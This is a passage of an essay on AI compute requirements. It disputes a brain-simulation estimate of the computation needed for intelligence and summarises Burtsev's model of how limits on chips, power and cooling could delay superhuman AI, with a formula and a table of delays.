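Since 2023, AI systems have done difficult intellectual work with the simplified units that Stiefel and Coggan considered inadequate. GPT-6 Astra, which proved or disproved several of Erdős's conjectures, doesn't simulate ion channels or genes. Genewein and colleagues list other recent examples: AI systems have proved a result about the equations of fluid flow (a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with an added force), translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

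Doing such work by simulating neurons in detail would have taken more electricity than the world produces. The sites that run these systems have about a gigawatt each and serve many users at once. So at least in mathematics and programming, the assumption that a machine needs as much computation as a detailed brain simulation is wrong by many orders of magnitude, unless these systems somehow do that much computation on a tiny fraction of the hardware.

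Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this kind of evidence. They don't count success in limited domains, such as chess or writing, as intelligence. They reserve the word for a system that replicates the highest human abilities, including agency and adapting to new situations. Their example of a hard task is building a footpath, which requires planning, tools and a variety of materials. Nothing on Genewein and colleagues' list involves physical work like that. The abilities machines still lack may be those that need far more computation.

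But the claim was that clever programs could not replace the brain's computation, and programs have since replaced it in some of the work that people find hardest. Anyone who still defends the estimate has to explain why building a footpath should need trillions of times more computation than finding a new proof. Evolution refined movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years and mathematics for almost no time, so the brain may do its oldest tasks far more efficiently than machines can. That is a reason to expect some large gaps, but hardly a gap of 10¹³.

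Another of their arguments is out of date. In 2023 they described general intelligence as a niche within AI research, unlikely to emerge without a massive, concentrated effort. According to Genewein and colleagues, many of the largest AI organisations now have general intelligence as a goal for the next decade.

### When software gets ahead of infrastructure

Energy limits might delay superhuman AI even if they don't make it impossible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how AI systems that help with AI research could speed up progress. It also includes a physical limit, because a developer may know how to build a more capable system but be unable to run it until there are enough chips, power and cooling.

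In the model, the compute that a system needs rises exponentially with its capability. Three quantities determine whether infrastructure causes a delay. Headroom, F, is the compute that infrastructure can support when the software first reaches human level, divided by the compute that a human-level system needs. Q is how many times more compute a superhuman system needs than a human-level one, and g is the growth rate of the available compute. Counting from the moment when the software reaches human level, infrastructure can support a superhuman system after

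waiting time = ln(Q ÷ F) ÷ g

Burtsev sets Q at 100 and g at 0.25 a year, which means that compute grows by 28 per cent annually. He applies the limit to a scenario in which AI speeds up research moderately, and the software takes 11.8 years to go from human level to superhuman. The delays work out like this:

| Headroom | Years until infrastructure can support superhuman AI | Delay to superhuman AI |
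|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | none |
| 2 | 15.6 | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 7.7 years |

With headroom of 0.75, infrastructure falls short even of human-level AI and delays that by 1.2 years as well.

Burtsev presents these values as assumptions for scenarios, not as estimates, and small changes to them have large effects. If a superhuman system needed only ten times as much compute as a human-level one, headroom of 2 would avoid any delay. If it needed 10,000 times as much, the wait would be 34 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on how quickly returns to compute diminish.

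Growth of 28 per cent a year is also far slower than recent growth at the largest site, where computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the wait with headroom of 2 would be 3.3 years instead of 15.6. But a single site can grow faster than the world's total, and the IEA expects data-centre capacity to double by 2030. That is about 19 per cent a year over four years, not counting gains from chips that do more work per watt. A rate near 28 per cent is plausible if spending levels off.

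Physical limits cause the longest delays when software improves fastest. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, the software goes from human level to superhuman in under six months. Even with headroom of 8, infrastructure that grows by 28 per cent a year would take 10.1 years to catch up, and infrastructure that doubles every seven months would take 2.1 years. These figures assume that AI systems can't make the software more efficient or speed up construction.

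Burtsev's model also assumes that the physical limit doesn't affect research, so a shortage of compute delays the use of a new system but not the work on the next one. In practice researchers need compute for experiments, so a shortage would slow them too and lengthen the delays. The model also sets no ceiling on infrastructure. Available compute keeps growing exponentially, so a superhuman system always becomes possible in time, whereas real sites eventually need more land, power and money than anyone will provide.
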